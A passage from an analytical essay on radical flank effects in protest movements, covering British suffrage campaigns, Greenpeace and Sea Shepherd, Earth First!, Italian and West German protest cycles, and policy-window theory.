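Suffragists next tried to amend the government's own bill. In January 1913 the Speaker of the House of Commons, James Lowther, ruled that adding women would make it a different bill, and the government withdrew it. The ruling was procedural, and there is little reason to think militancy influenced it. But the ruling persuaded many suffragettes that Parliament would never deal with them honestly.

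The NUWSS had already changed its policy in response to the broken promises. In May 1912 it stopped trying to be friendly to all parties and began to support Labour candidates, who would often take votes from Liberals. It set up an Election Fighting Fund, which raised about £4,000 in each of its first two years. Labour in turn pledged to accept no further extension of the vote that left women out.

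The WSPU had some influence on this decision. It had attacked Liberal candidates since 1906, and for years a section of the NUWSS had also wanted a tougher election policy. Members who could not get one sometimes left for the WSPU. But the idea of backing Labour came from inside the NUWSS. Its Newcastle society had supported a Labour candidate as early as 1907, and Ethel Bentham, one of the society's leaders, proposed a national version of the policy that year. Holton concludes that the WSPU's example and Liberal women's growing anger with Asquith eventually forced the NUWSS leadership to change its policy.

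If she is right, the radicals made the moderates more effective by changing what the moderates did. Haines's definition of a flank effect doesn't cover this, because it requires outsiders to treat the moderates differently. The WSPU did not welcome the result. From October 1912 it opposed Labour candidates as well, and its supporters disrupted NUWSS meetings at which Labour or Liberal politicians spoke.

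The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele, in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, considers the Labour alliance central to women's inclusion in the 1918 law. The claim is plausible, though the alliance was never tested as its designers intended, in a general election in which Liberals lost seats over women's suffrage. The war prevented a general election until after women had the vote.

### War and the 1918 Act

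The WSPU stopped its campaign when war began in August 1914, and the government released the suffragette prisoners. Emmeline and Christabel Pankhurst vocally supported the war. The NUWSS turned mainly to relief work but resumed lobbying in early 1916.

Women's suffrage returned to Parliament because men who had left home to fight could lose their right to vote under the existing law. The government had to change the rules before the next election, and suffragists insisted that any change include women. In October 1916 a conference of members from both Houses began meeting under Lowther, the Speaker who had ended the suffragists' hopes in 1913. In January 1917 it recommended that women who were householders, or married to householders, be allowed to vote from the age of 30 or 35. The age limit would keep women from outnumbering men on the register.

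Lloyd George, a suffragist, had replaced Asquith as prime minister by then. In May 1917 the Commons gave the resulting bill its second reading by 329 votes to 40, and in June it approved the clause on women by 385 to 55. The Representation of the People Act became law in February 1918. It gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to about 8.4 million women over 30, roughly eight times as many women as the 1910 bill would have.

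This makes it harder to judge whether, and how much, the 1912 defeat harmed the cause. Without militancy, a million women might have voted a few years earlier. But the broader law of 1918 grew out of a general reform of the franchise, and the NUWSS could benefit from that reform because the failure of the narrow bills had pushed it toward Labour and votes for all adults.

### What historians credit

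June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, gives the militants much of the credit for the vote. In her view, they made it an issue politicians could no longer ignore, after decades of polite campaigning had failed to do so. Martin Pugh and Brian Harrison think militancy delayed the vote. Pugh stresses that opinion in Parliament had already been moving toward women's suffrage since the 1890s, before militancy began. Harrison, who studied the anti-suffragists, argues that violence gave them arguments and allies. Fawcett came to a similar view, and The Spectator's *Did the Suffragettes really win women the vote* quotes her calling the suffragettes "the most powerful allies" the anti-suffragists had.

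The two sides are partly describing different years. The growth of the NUWSS after 1907 and the vote of 1908 support Purvis on the early militancy. The defeats of 1912 and 1913 give Pugh and Harrison a better case about the later violence. But Purvis can reply that a majority of 179 had not produced a law either, so losing it did women less harm than it seems. The door that Pugh describes as opening had been opening since at least 1897, and women still did not have the vote.

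Holton fully agrees with neither side. She objects to histories that treat the two wings as separate and hostile from the start, since they shared members, platforms and many ideas. She also rejects the belief that the cause was in decline by 1913, because the NUWSS was still growing. But she thinks the NUWSS's alliance with Labour mattered far more than the WSPU's violence.

Quantitative work has so far focused on other questions. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, a computational study published in 2026, compares the kinds of reasoning that supporters and opponents used in 6,531 parliamentary speeches about suffrage. Matching those speeches to the dates of militant attacks could show whether disorder became a more common argument against the vote after 1912.

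Those who credit militancy also argue that it still mattered in 1917 because ministers feared it would return after the war. That fear would have been reasonable. Millions of soldiers would be coming home, Russia was in revolution, and the government would hardly have wanted to resume force-feeding women who had spent the war in munitions factories. But the argument rests mostly on inference, because politicians had good reason to hide such a fear and the Speaker's conference met in private.

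Their public statements suggest the opposite. In March 1917 Asquith, who now supported women's suffrage, told the Commons that the militant campaign had stopped, so nobody could accuse Parliament of giving in to violence. He may have wanted a dignified reason for changing his mind. Even so, his remark fits the argument that governments concede more easily when it doesn't look like surrender. The WSPU's leaders were by then among the government's keenest supporters, so they were unlikely to be a threat. Canada also gave most of its women the national vote in 1918, though it had never had an arson campaign to fear.

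## When established moderate organizations produce radical splinters

Many radicals used to work inside moderate organizations and left because those organizations had grown cautious. If success made the moderates cautious, then it also produced the radicals, and nobody chose when the radical flank would appear. People who argue for early or late action usually assume that someone can. The flank would then appear late in the movement's organizational development, after the moderates have staff, money and access. By that time the public may or may not be paying attention, and there may be nobody to bargain with.

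### From access to a split

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels asked why a small group of cautious officials ran the German Social Democratic Party, which claimed to believe in both democracy and revolution. He called his answer the iron law of oligarchy. Any large organization, he argued, needs full-time officials, who come to know more than ordinary members and control the funds and the newspapers. They also depend on the organization for their living, so they avoid anything that might lead the state to close it down.

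Activist groups can go through something similar once politicians start to listen to them. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes how access to politicians divided the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. The moderates kept to polite lobbying for small cuts in weapons spending, because they thought nothing else would keep elected officials receptive. The radicals wanted to change defense policy altogether, and some broke into secure sites, poured their own blood on weapons and hammered on them. Lobbyists who had worked to get meetings with politicians would have had little patience with these tactics.

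Paid staff have a similar effect. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg compared American pro-choice organizations over time in a 1988 article. She argued that entrepreneurs start movement organizations and professionals stabilize them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*. According to the university's *Organizational Issues* (2014), professionals tend to bring in membership lists, voting rules and formal governance, which help a group survive bad years, but professional groups also shift toward institutionalized tactics. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates the same trend with less tactical innovation.

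A member who wants to try something risky must now get it past a committee and perhaps a lawyer. Colleagues thinking about next year's budget have good reason to vote no. After losing a few votes, she may drift away or fight the leadership until it expels her.

Kretschmer argues that splits are common when a movement is doing well, because members have less reason to settle their differences and there is enough money and interest to support a new group. Outsiders hardly notice these splits if the old organization survives. They notice conflict more during a decline, even when the conflict is not new. In the British anti-nuclear movement, the main disagreements had existed from the beginning but became much more visible once the movement was shrinking.

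A splinter group needs supporters, often people who already give to the organization it left, so it has an incentive to stress how the two groups differ. This may help the moderates, because when the splinter insults them in public, outsiders can easily tell the two apart, as Gupta's argument requires.

### Conditions under which groups stay radical

Michels's law has many exceptions, and Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash set out several in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966). They agreed that when a movement settles into a routine after its charismatic early years, its core tends to grow conservative while increasingly radical splinters break away, but they thought the outcome depended on the organization.

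An organization that selects its members carefully and aims to change individuals, as a religious sect does, needs less approval from society, so it has less reason to soften its goals. A group that is losing supporters to a more radical rival may move toward that rival. If the leaders are more radical than the members, apathy among the members can also make the organization more radical, because it gives the leaders the power that Michels described and lets them use it to pursue their own goals.

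Zald and Ash's account of splits is harder to reconcile with the idea that success produces radicals. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) explain in *Infighting and Insurrection* that organizations tend to resist splits if they ask little of their members and let them belong to other groups. Exclusive organizations, which demand a lot of time and strict loyalty to principles, split more often. A large conservation charity that asks only for a yearly subscription should therefore be fairly unlikely to split.

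William Gamson's study of 53 protest groups supports the same conclusion. He found that centralized, hierarchical groups were best at avoiding splits, but he counted only formal schisms. His data would probably not include a lobbyist who resigned from a charity and started a militant group a year later.

### Greenpeace and Sea Shepherd

Sea Shepherd, a group known for ramming and sinking whaling ships, is a well-known example of a radical splinter. Its founder, Paul Watson, had joined the early Greenpeace voyages against American nuclear tests in Alaska. In March 1977, during a protest in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, he took a seal hunter's club and threw it into the water. Greenpeace's board then voted eleven to one to remove him, with Watson casting the only vote against.

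The people involved disagree about the reason. According to EBSCO's *Watson Founds the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society*, the board accused Watson of vigilantism, and he replied that vigilantes were bound to appear where there were no environmental police. Watson recalls in Howler that the board told him to apologize to the sealer and he refused. Greenpeace's leaders were certainly worried about its reputation. The Independent reports that Robert Hunter, Greenpeace's first president, had backed away from one of Watson's plans to disrupt the seal hunt because it might bring bad publicity.

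But Hunter's explanation is mostly about Watson's character. Greenpeace's *Paul Watson* quotes him as writing that Watson shouldered everyone else aside and went around to other offices "acting out the role of mutineer." In *Greenpeace Meets George Orwell*, Watson (2011) blames Patrick Moore, who proposed the motion and, in Watson's view, wanted to lead Greenpeace himself.

Institutionalization only partly explains this split. Greenpeace had several offices and a public image to protect in 1977, but it was only about six years old, and Watson says he never worked there for money. His attacks on its well-paid "bureaucrats" date from 2011, when it had become a very large organization. In the Paul Watson Foundation's *Where To From Here* (2022), he names five directors, including Hunter, who voted against him but later joined him at Sea Shepherd, so they can't have objected very deeply to his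 methods.

The Fund for Animals, an American charity, gave Watson a grant for Sea Shepherd's first ship in 1978, and the next year he used the ship to ram a whaler, the *Sierra*. He contrasted his group with Greenpeace, which he accused of photographing dying whales instead of saving them. By his account on Sea Shepherd's website, when a reporter told him that Greenpeace had called him an eco-terrorist, he called its members "the Avon ladies of the environmental movement" because they raised money door to door.

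Sea Shepherd later split in a similar way, and the institutional causes are much clearer in its case. At Japan's request, Interpol issued a notice in 2012 that exposed Watson to arrest abroad. In RNZ's *He's walked the plank* (2022), Watson says the American branch asked him to leave its board in 2019 because the notice prevented it from insuring its directors. He says the board told him in June 2022 that it would now concentrate on science and work with governments, and could no longer be confrontational. The branch's new science director said he would not have taken the job if Watson had still been in charge.

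Haans Siver, first officer on one of the branch's ships in Mexico, told RNZ that her crew had orders to leave illegal fishing nets in the water and report them to the Mexican navy, which never came in the two months she was there. She left early. Watson resigned and founded another direct-action group. The branch's own statement is milder and describes him as stepping back from management in 2014 and again in 2019. Insurance, professional staff and government partners all gave the branch more to lose from confrontation, much as Michels would have expected. But Watson was at the center of both splits, so his personality probably contributed too.

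Greenpeace did well after Watson left. It lobbied countries to join the International Whaling Commission and vote for conservation, and in 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Greenpeace credits the moratorium largely to its own campaign and that of the World Wide Fund for Nature. By 2022 Greenpeace's yearly budget was over €100 million. It was moderate only compared with Watson's splinter group, since it also kept steering inflatable boats between harpoons and whales.

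It is hard to say whether Sea Shepherd helped. Greenpeace had started its whaling campaign in 1975, two years before the split. Greenpeace complains that people have blamed it for Sea Shepherd's actions, often to damage its reputation for nonviolence. That would be a negative flank effect. Watson claims that sinking two Icelandic ships in 1986 cost the whalers $10 million and shut them down for a decade. If he is right, the sinkings helped whales, but they didn't necessarily bring Greenpeace money or access.

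### Earth First! and the wilderness lobby

Earth First! came out of organizations that were much older and more established than Greenpeace had been. In 1979 the US Forest Service finished a review of about 62 million acres of roadless land and recommended that Congress protect about 15 million of them as wilderness. The large conservation groups had kept their requests modest to seem reasonable. Dave Foreman, who had lobbied for the Wilderness Society in Washington, concluded that this moderation had gained them very little, since the timber and mining industries had made extreme demands and got most of what they wanted. He also complained that conservation was turning from a cause into a career.

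In April 1980 Foreman and four friends, most of whom had worked for or with conservation groups, founded Earth First! with the slogan "No compromise in defense of Mother Earth." They gave it no formal membership or paid hierarchy, partly so that it wouldn't become the kind of organization they had left. For its first big publicity stunt, in March 1981, the group unrolled a long strip of black plastic down Glen Canyon Dam to make it look cracked. Some of its supporters later sabotaged logging equipment and drove spikes into trees.

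Foreman's reasons fit the institutional account better than Watson's do, but they raise a problem for the claim that nobody chooses when a flank appears. He later recalled that conservationists had discussed the usefulness of a group extreme enough to make the Sierra Club look moderate, so he had a flank effect in mind from the start. Still, he seems to have acted when he lost patience with the review, which was not necessarily the best time for the moderates.

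The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the first half of the 1980s. Many people joined because James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, alarmed them by seeking more drilling and mining on public land. In 1984 Congress protected some 8 million acres of new wilderness. But in 1982 a federal appeals court had found the Forest Service's review legally inadequate, in a case brought by California. That ruling put logging plans in doubt and gave both sides a reason to compromise, regardless of what Earth First! did.

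The moderates' arguments may have changed as well. *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects*, a dissertation, examines the Sierra Club's campaign materials from 1970 to 2000 to see whether the club began to question accepted ideas about people's relation to the earth after Earth First! had done so. It compares the Humane Society with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals in the same way. Both older organizations kept introducing new arguments as they aged, which Michels would not have expected. A shift after 1980 could have come from the radicals or from ecological ideas that both they and the moderates were reading in the 1970s.

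### Splits in young organizations

Splits in the National Organization for Women (NOW), founded in 1966, do not fit well with the view that institutionalization is the main cause of radical splinters. If it were, young organizations should rarely split, and members who left older ones should mostly be radicals. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe two splits in NOW's early days. Conservative members from Ohio walked out when NOW decided to support abortion rights, and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Many members with ties to labor unions left when NOW endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, because the amendment would have invalidated laws that protected working women.

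Both groups left because NOW had gone too far for them, much as Lewis Tappan had left Garrison's allies in 1840. NOW also lost radicals. Ti-Grace Atkinson, the president of its New York chapter, left in 1968 after failing to abolish its hierarchy of officers. NOW was only two years old, so its success could hardly have made it conservative yet.

Earth First! had no hierarchy of officials who might grow cautious, but it also disappointed some activists. The Earth Liberation Front, whose members burned buildings, emerged in the United States in the mid-1990s out of frustration with both mainstream and radical environmentalism, according to *The Rhetoric of Eco-Revolutionary Activism* (Olson 2017). Stop AI also broke with PauseAI, a milder group that campaigns against advanced AI, when both were young. The armed groups of the 1970s in Italy and West Germany arose more from the decline of a whole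 wave of protest than from any one organization's caution.

Groups of any age can evidently split over aims or power. Success probably makes radical splits more likely, because it gives dissenters a grievance and makes it easier to fund a new group, but these splits can also happen without it.

### What a split does to the evidence

Even if success is only one cause of splinters among several, it makes flank effects hard to measure. Suppose the income of the medical charity that campaigns against the dry-cleaning solvent has been growing by 20 percent a year and has reached $2.88 million. Some impatient members leave to block factory gates, and the next year the charity raises $3.46 million. A researcher who compares the two years might credit the protesters with the extra $580,000, but another year of ordinary growth would have brought in the same amount. Growth can also hide harm. If the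 charity had raised only $3.1 million, its income would still have risen, although the protesters might have cost it $360,000.

A minister might also find the charity easier to work with once its most militant members have left. This could happen even if they gave up activism altogether, so the benefit is different from that of having radicals nearby.

Timing can sometimes distinguish between these explanations. Greenpeace voted to remove Watson in 1977, but Sea Shepherd didn't ram the *Sierra* until 1979. If Greenpeace gained from his departure, its income should have started to grow faster soon after the vote. If it gained from the contrast with Sea Shepherd, the faster growth should have come mostly after the ramming. However, Greenpeace's national groups formed Greenpeace International in 1979, which could also have increased its income. Comparing Greenpeace with conservation groups that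 were growing as fast but had no splinter would help.

Haines's civil rights data are somewhat vulnerable to this problem, because the moderates' outside income had been rising since 1957, three years before students founded SNCC. The British NUWSS is a better case, because it had grown slowly before the suffragettes appeared, and the suffragettes had not split from it. An earlier boom among the moderates therefore can't explain both the militants' appearance and the NUWSS's rapid growth afterward.

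## Radicalization as a protest cycle declines

A radical flank can also form without any organization splitting. When nationwide protests fade, the people who keep protesting tend to be the most committed, and some of them turn to violence. By this late stage of the protest cycle, the surviving moderate organizations are often well established and public attention has usually passed its peak, but bargaining may be open, stalled or over.

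In *Power in Movement*, Tarrow traces the start of a protest cycle to "early risers", whose demands are often narrow. If these early protesters succeed, or merely escape repression, others conclude that the authorities are vulnerable and add demands of their own. Opponents who feel threatened organize too. As protest spreads, people invent new ways to protest, and organized groups act alongside people who don't belong to any group.

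Tarrow's first example is the revolutions of 1848. He used a published chronology to count protests, uprisings and similar events across Europe from March 1847 to August 1849, and the monthly totals rose and fell sharply. After the spring of 1848, peaceful demonstrations and public meetings began to disappear from the record, and by the end of the year it consisted almost entirely of armed conflict and foreign intervention. Foreign armies caused some of that change, so protesters becoming more radical does not explain all of it.

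### From a shrinking crowd to a secret group

The process begins with exhaustion. Protest is risky and tiring, and Tarrow argues that people at the edge of a movement, who are generally more moderate, give up sooner than those at its core. Suppose that 9,500 ordinary citizens and 500 militants march against the dry-cleaning solvent. A year later, 80 percent of the ordinary marchers and 10 percent of the militants have stopped coming, leaving 1,900 ordinary marchers and 450 militants. The militants' share of the crowd has risen from 5 percent to 19 percent, although there are fewer militants and their views haven't changed.

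The share of protests that are violent could rise in the same way. For the amount of violence to rise as well, the people who remain must start to behave differently. They might do so partly because nobody is holding them back. In *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization*, Hobbs and Onursal (2025) built formal models in which protesters differ in how much risk and hardship they will accept. In these models, having enough moderates present limits the radicals' willingness to escalate. Data from the Mass Mobilization Project, which records protests, supported the models' predictions.

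As the protest cycle declines, some of the movement's leaders soften their demands and look for a compromise, or run for office. Others make harsher demands to keep the militants they still have. Tarrow calls these responses institutionalization and radicalization, and he thinks each encourages the other.

Competition makes the division worse. Many organizations form while crowds are growing and recruits are plentiful, and some remain after the crowds shrink. If three new groups are competing for the 450 remaining militants, each has a reason to show that it is more determined than the others, and none gains much by sounding like the medical charity. More drastic action may also bring back reporters who have lost interest in marches.

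Governments commonly grant some groups' claims and repress other groups, which separates moderates from radicals. Those who have entered negotiations or elections are fairly safe, so the police can concentrate on the people still protesting in the street. Tarrow argues that this can push radicals into closed, sectarian organizations and toward more violent methods, including terrorism in extreme cases. A group in hiding hears less from sympathizers who think it has gone too far.

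Radicalization is not inevitable as a protest cycle declines. Tarrow describes Eitan Alimi's comparison of two Jewish settler campaigns against removal from Palestinian land. The Gaza withdrawal was largely nonviolent, but the evacuation of Amona in the West Bank in February 2006 was not. Alimi attributes the difference to coordination among the groups' leaders, who kept in contact and agreed on informal rules during the Gaza campaign. This arrangement had broken down by the time of the Amona evacuation.

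### Violence in the Italian cycle

Much of the theory comes from studies of Italy. Tarrow's *Democracy and Disorder* (1989) used statistics on protest over time, newspapers, archives and interviews to trace how a wave of protest spread from students and workers in the late 1960s to almost every part of Italian society. Della Porta and Tarrow's *Unwanted Children* (1986) studied political violence from 1966 to 1973.

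Della Porta and Rucht (1995), in *Left-Libertarian Movements in Context*, summarize the finding that violence at the start was unplanned and involved crowds, while organized violence by small groups predominated at the end. They extend the period to 1976, when the Red Brigades, a left-wing underground group, committed their first premeditated murder. The finding is narrower than the claim that violence grows as participation falls, because it concerns who was violent and how, not how much violence there was.

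The years after 1976 fit the broader claim better. The women's movement, which had campaigned on a large scale for legal abortion, split into small collectives, and students rarely joined protests. Small youth groups fought neofascists, drug dealers and the police almost daily, and some of their members joined terrorist organizations. In 1978 the Red Brigades kidnapped and killed Aldo Moro, the president of the governing Christian Democratic Party. The government adopted emergency measures, and mass protest declined further.

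So violence also helped to drive people away from protests. In *Disentangling Protest Cycles*, Jung (2010) found something similar by applying event-history analysis, a statistical method for studying when events occur, to an existing dataset on protest in Western Europe. As movements demobilized, institutionalization and growing violence together explained why protests became less frequent. The usual account treats violence as a result of the decline, while Jung treats it as one of the causes. Both could be true, since a riot may keep moderates at home, and their absence makes the next protest more likely to turn violent.

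### West Germany and the role of parties

West Germany is a good comparison because its student movement also peaked in 1968. Koopmans's *The Dynamics of Protest Waves* (1993) studies the country's protest waves from 1965 to 1989, and his book *Democracy from Below* (1995) analyzes more than 3,000 protest events from the same years. Tarrow reports that Koopmans concluded from his work on Germany that radicalization is the dominant outcome when a regime offers protesters few channels, represses them and refuses to reform. On this view, a decline in protest need not lead to much violence if the authorities remain open to change.

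Della Porta and Rucht's history of Italy and West Germany allows a rough check. The main left-wing parties were the Communists in Italy and the Social Democrats in West Germany.

| Country and years | Mass protest | Violence | Main left-wing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1967–76 | Very high | From crowds at first, later from small groups | Mostly an ally until about 1974 |
| Italy, 1977–83 | Low, with short revivals | Terrorism at its peak | Mostly a rival; backed the government, 1977–79 |
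| Italy, 1984–90 | Moderate, mostly local | Almost none | An ally again |
| West Germany, 1967–69 | High among students, then collapsing | Occasional street clashes | Governing with conservatives, hostile |
| West Germany, 1970–74 | Growing, mostly moderate | Little, apart from some terrorism and squatting | Governing, open to reform |
| West Germany, 1975–82 | Growing to hundreds of thousands | High, including terrorism | Governing, retreating from reform |
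| West Germany, 1983–90 | Record size, then fading | Mostly at the fringe | In opposition, friendly |

Shrinking crowds are not enough to produce widespread violence. By the early 1970s, West Germany's student movement had collapsed and its main organization, the Socialist German Student Alliance, had dissolved itself. A few activists formed terrorist groups, but many others joined citizens' groups or the Social Democrats, because Chancellor Willy Brandt's government, elected in 1969, seemed to offer real reform.

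Violence then increased while protest was growing. Official figures show more nonpeaceful demonstrations in 1981 than in any year since 1970. Antinuclear protests in 1979 and 1981 each drew about 100,000 people, and a peace demonstration in Bonn in the autumn of 1981 drew 300,000. Treating the terrorists as remnants of the student wave and the street fighters as part of a new one could partly save the theory. But the years around 1980 would then be both late in one cycle and early in another, so almost any violence would fit the theory.

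Della Porta and Rucht think the main left-wing party had the most influence on radicalization. When it moved toward the center, protesters had fewer ways to reach decision-makers and became more radical. When it moved left, they became less radical. The table fits this explanation better than one based on crowd size, but it has only seven rows, and della Porta and Rucht drew their hypothesis from the same history. Radicalization also affected the party, because terrorism pushed the Italian Communists further from reform.

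The late 1980s better fit the idea that protest radicalizes as a cycle declines. Kriesi, Koopmans and colleagues note in their book chapter *The Dynamics of Protest Waves* (which has the same title as Koopmans's article) that West German protest declined after 1986, even though the movements' political opportunities seemed better than ever. The Social Democrats had become friendlier and the Greens were winning seats. Della Porta and Rucht suggest that protest had become so normal that a militant fringe was encouraged to form around it. This fringe, the *Autonomen*, could bring out several thousand people prepared for militant action, while most other groups had turned to quieter work. This is close to what Tarrow would predict, although the fringe stayed small.

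Della Porta's later book, *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), compares left-wing underground groups in Italy and Germany with right-wing groups in Italy, ethnonationalists in Spain and Islamist organizations. If groups with such different aims went underground in similar ways, Marxist ideology can't be the whole explanation. But a comparison of clandestine groups can't show how many declining movements never produced any.

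### What moderates gained

Tarrow argues that protest cycles often increase the power of intermediate groups, which can claim to stand for change without breaking the rules themselves. He thinks this is why Martin Luther King Jr. became the symbol of the civil rights movement, although more aggressive groups such as SNCC and CORE did much of the hard work. This is a positive radical flank effect, but Tarrow doesn't tie it to the violence at the end of a cycle. In his account, officials respond to the total amount of disorder more than to any one group's demands, so it is hard to attribute a reform to particular radicals.

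The clearest case in Italy came while protest was still high. Trade union leaders decided to "ride the tiger" of workers' anger by using spontaneous and often violent action in the factories to strengthen their position with employers. They also took over the shop-floor committees that had sprung up without them. In these years Italy gained parts of a modern system of industrial relations, but very little other reform. Nearly full employment in the early 1960s had already strengthened the workers, so the violence may not deserve much of the credit. Still, the unions could benefit because they were old and well organized and had someone to bargain with.

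The later terrorism did moderates more harm than good. The government often banned marches and gave the police new powers, and activists and bystanders died in street fights and police operations. Parliament legalized abortion in 1978, when terrorism was near its height, but terrorism is an unlikely cause because the mass campaign for legalization had ended in 1976. As terrorism declined during the 1980s, officials became more willing to bargain. Environmentalists won seats on local councils and took charge of new environmental departments. Tarrow found that the Italian cycle's main lasting result was a wider range of ways to take part in politics, but the whole wave produced that result, including hundreds of thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

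In West Germany, the student protests of the late 1960s may have helped create the mood for Brandt's reforms, but the terrorist groups of the 1970s formed too late to have brought him to power. They mostly strengthened demands for law and order. In 1972 Brandt himself introduced rules to keep radical activists out of the civil service.

After 1983, a conservative government in West Germany bargained with the mainstream of the movements and kept repressing the radical wing. Della Porta and Rucht's explanation is that the movements had become too large and had too much public support for a frontal attack. This is simpler than a positive flank effect, which would also depend on the government distinguishing moderates from radicals. The mainstream had also become less radical, which made bargaining easier. Still, the peace movement failed to stop the deployment of American cruise missiles, despite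 organizing the largest demonstrations in West German history.

Karapin argues in *Protest Politics in Germany* that waves of left-wing protest widened both the political agenda and participation. A 2009 Rorotoko interview about the book, also titled *Protest Politics in Germany*, describes one conflict in which protesters won Social Democratic allies and concessions from a state government while the movement was still growing. These gains encouraged more protest until the authorities gave in.

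### Early violence and nonviolent radicals

The interview also describes violence at the start of a wave. In September 1991, about a hundred right-wing attackers besieged an apartment building for foreign residents in Hoyerswerda, in eastern Germany, while up to five hundred people watched and supported them. After a week, officials removed the foreigners from the town, and similar attacks followed across the country. The suffragettes' arson also fits poorly with the idea that movements radicalize as they decline, because the moderate NUWSS was still gaining thousands of members at the time.

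Studies that count protests in newspapers can also overstate radicalization. Editors who have lost interest in an issue may ignore a peaceful march of two hundred people but still report a firebomb. The share of violent protests in the data would then rise even if the real share had stayed the same. Police records would help, but they could be biased too, because police tend to watch a movement more closely once they consider it dangerous.

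Nonviolent radicals may follow a different course from the groups in these studies. A group that blocks roads but rejects violence can refuse to escalate even as its crowds shrink. Italy's campaign against cruise missiles from 1981 to 1983, at the end of the country's years of terrorism, used nonviolent direct action, including the occupation of a military base. It brought the Communists, the newer left-wing groups and religious pacifists back together, and violence was rare. Members of a fading movement can also stop protesting. Tarrow cites Hanspeter Kriesi's finding that movement organizations may enter conventional politics, become businesses or service providers, turn inward as self-help groups, or radicalize.

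The terrorists of the 1970s are weak evidence against the view that radicals help most late, because that view assumes a settlement would calm the conflict. The Italian unions could call off a strike, but no moderate could promise that the Red Brigades would stop, so s in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Conceding after a murder would also have looked like surrender, which raises M.

The order of events can make violence look like the cause of a failed reform. It can also mislead in the other direction. If moderates enter parliament and a few militants go underground in the same years, both because the movement is exhausted, the militants may seem to have helped the moderates when they did nothing for them. A fairer test of the view that radical flanks help more late in a cycle would use radicals who escalated while crowds were still large and moderates were already bargaining, as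 in the Italian factories around 1969.

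## The view that events matter more than stages

People who hold the fourth view think radicals help moderates mainly by acting when there is a chance to change the law, whether the issue is obscure or famous and whether the moderates are new or well established. Such a chance may last only a few weeks, while a movement can stay at the same stage for years. Supporters of this view could point to the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, after which the American antislavery vote rose sharply even though the main demand stayed the same.

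### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy windows in a 1984 study of the American federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he thought that noticing a problem, asking experts for solutions and choosing the best one could happen in any order, and he described these steps as separate streams.

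The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Statistics or a crisis can draw attention to a problem, but even a major crisis may not hold that attention for long unless it confirms a worry people already had.

The policy stream contains proposals that civil servants, academics, legislators' staff and interest groups circulate and revise, often for years. Kingdon called this process "softening". A proposal tends to survive if specialists think it would work, it fits their values, its cost is tolerable, and the public and elected officials might accept it.

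The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and who holds office. An election can change it overnight.

Major change becomes possible when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and someone in power wants to adopt it, but most of these opportunities pass before anyone uses them. Somebody usually has to connect the three conditions. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they often have a favorite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to.

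Suppose that a tank of the dry-cleaning solvent explodes and kills nine people, and the health minister wants a plan by Friday. She may adopt the medical charity's phase-out bill if officials have already read and costed it, but if the charity has yet to start drafting, she will probably have moved on by the time it finishes. The protesters at the factory gates can keep the explosion in the news and make delay embarrassing, but they can't do several years of drafting in a week. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. The charity's bill might therefore help the protesters hold the minister's attention, as well as benefiting from their protests.

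### Which groups gain from an event

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition of a *potential* focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrated in one place or community. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

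Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. These events could also mobilize interest groups, which then tried to expand or contain the issue. Groups that were losing before the event usually have the most to gain, because it gives them evidence that their opponents can't easily dismiss. Groups that like existing policy have to explain the event away, for example by calling it a freak accident.

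Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in March 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stalled for fourteen years. The damage was easy to see, and environmental groups could use it to recruit members and raise money. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. It did little visible damage, and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already entrenched.

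An event already brings attention, so radicals who act after one have to add something else. They might keep the story in the news after reporters would have dropped it, or direct blame at a company that wants to call the event bad luck. This should be easier when attention is already rising, as Wouters and Lefevere found in their Belgian study.

### Three strategies

Acting "at the right moment" can mean three different things, and each requires different preparation.

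| Strategy | Who sets the date | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Act just after an event | Nobody | People who can act within days, a demand that fits the event, and moderates with a finished proposal |
| Act before a scheduled decision | A government or company | Knowledge of who decides and what they can grant, moderates in contact with them, and time for the pressure to work |
| Create the event | The radicals | Trained volunteers, a target likely to react visibly, and a way to show the problem as well as the protest |

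The first strategy is hard to plan, because a group may have to keep volunteers ready for years. The second is easier to plan, but opponents also know the date. The third seems to let radicals act without waiting, and the Seabrook arrests of 1977 show that it can work. But unlike an oil spill, which reveals the harm itself, a blockade shows only how strongly the blockaders feel.

Rosa Parks's arrest in Montgomery, Alabama, became a focusing event partly because local organizers were prepared and decided to treat it as one. In March 1955 the police had arrested Claudette Colvin, a Black 15-year-old, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Local Black leaders considered a boycott but decided against it. On December 1 the police arrested Parks for the same offense. The Women's Political Council, a Black women's group that had warned the mayor of a possible boycott the year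 before, printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight, and the boycott began four days later. Leaders also thought that Parks, a respected officer of the local NAACP, would win more sympathy than a teenager.

### Genetically modified crops after the BSE crisis

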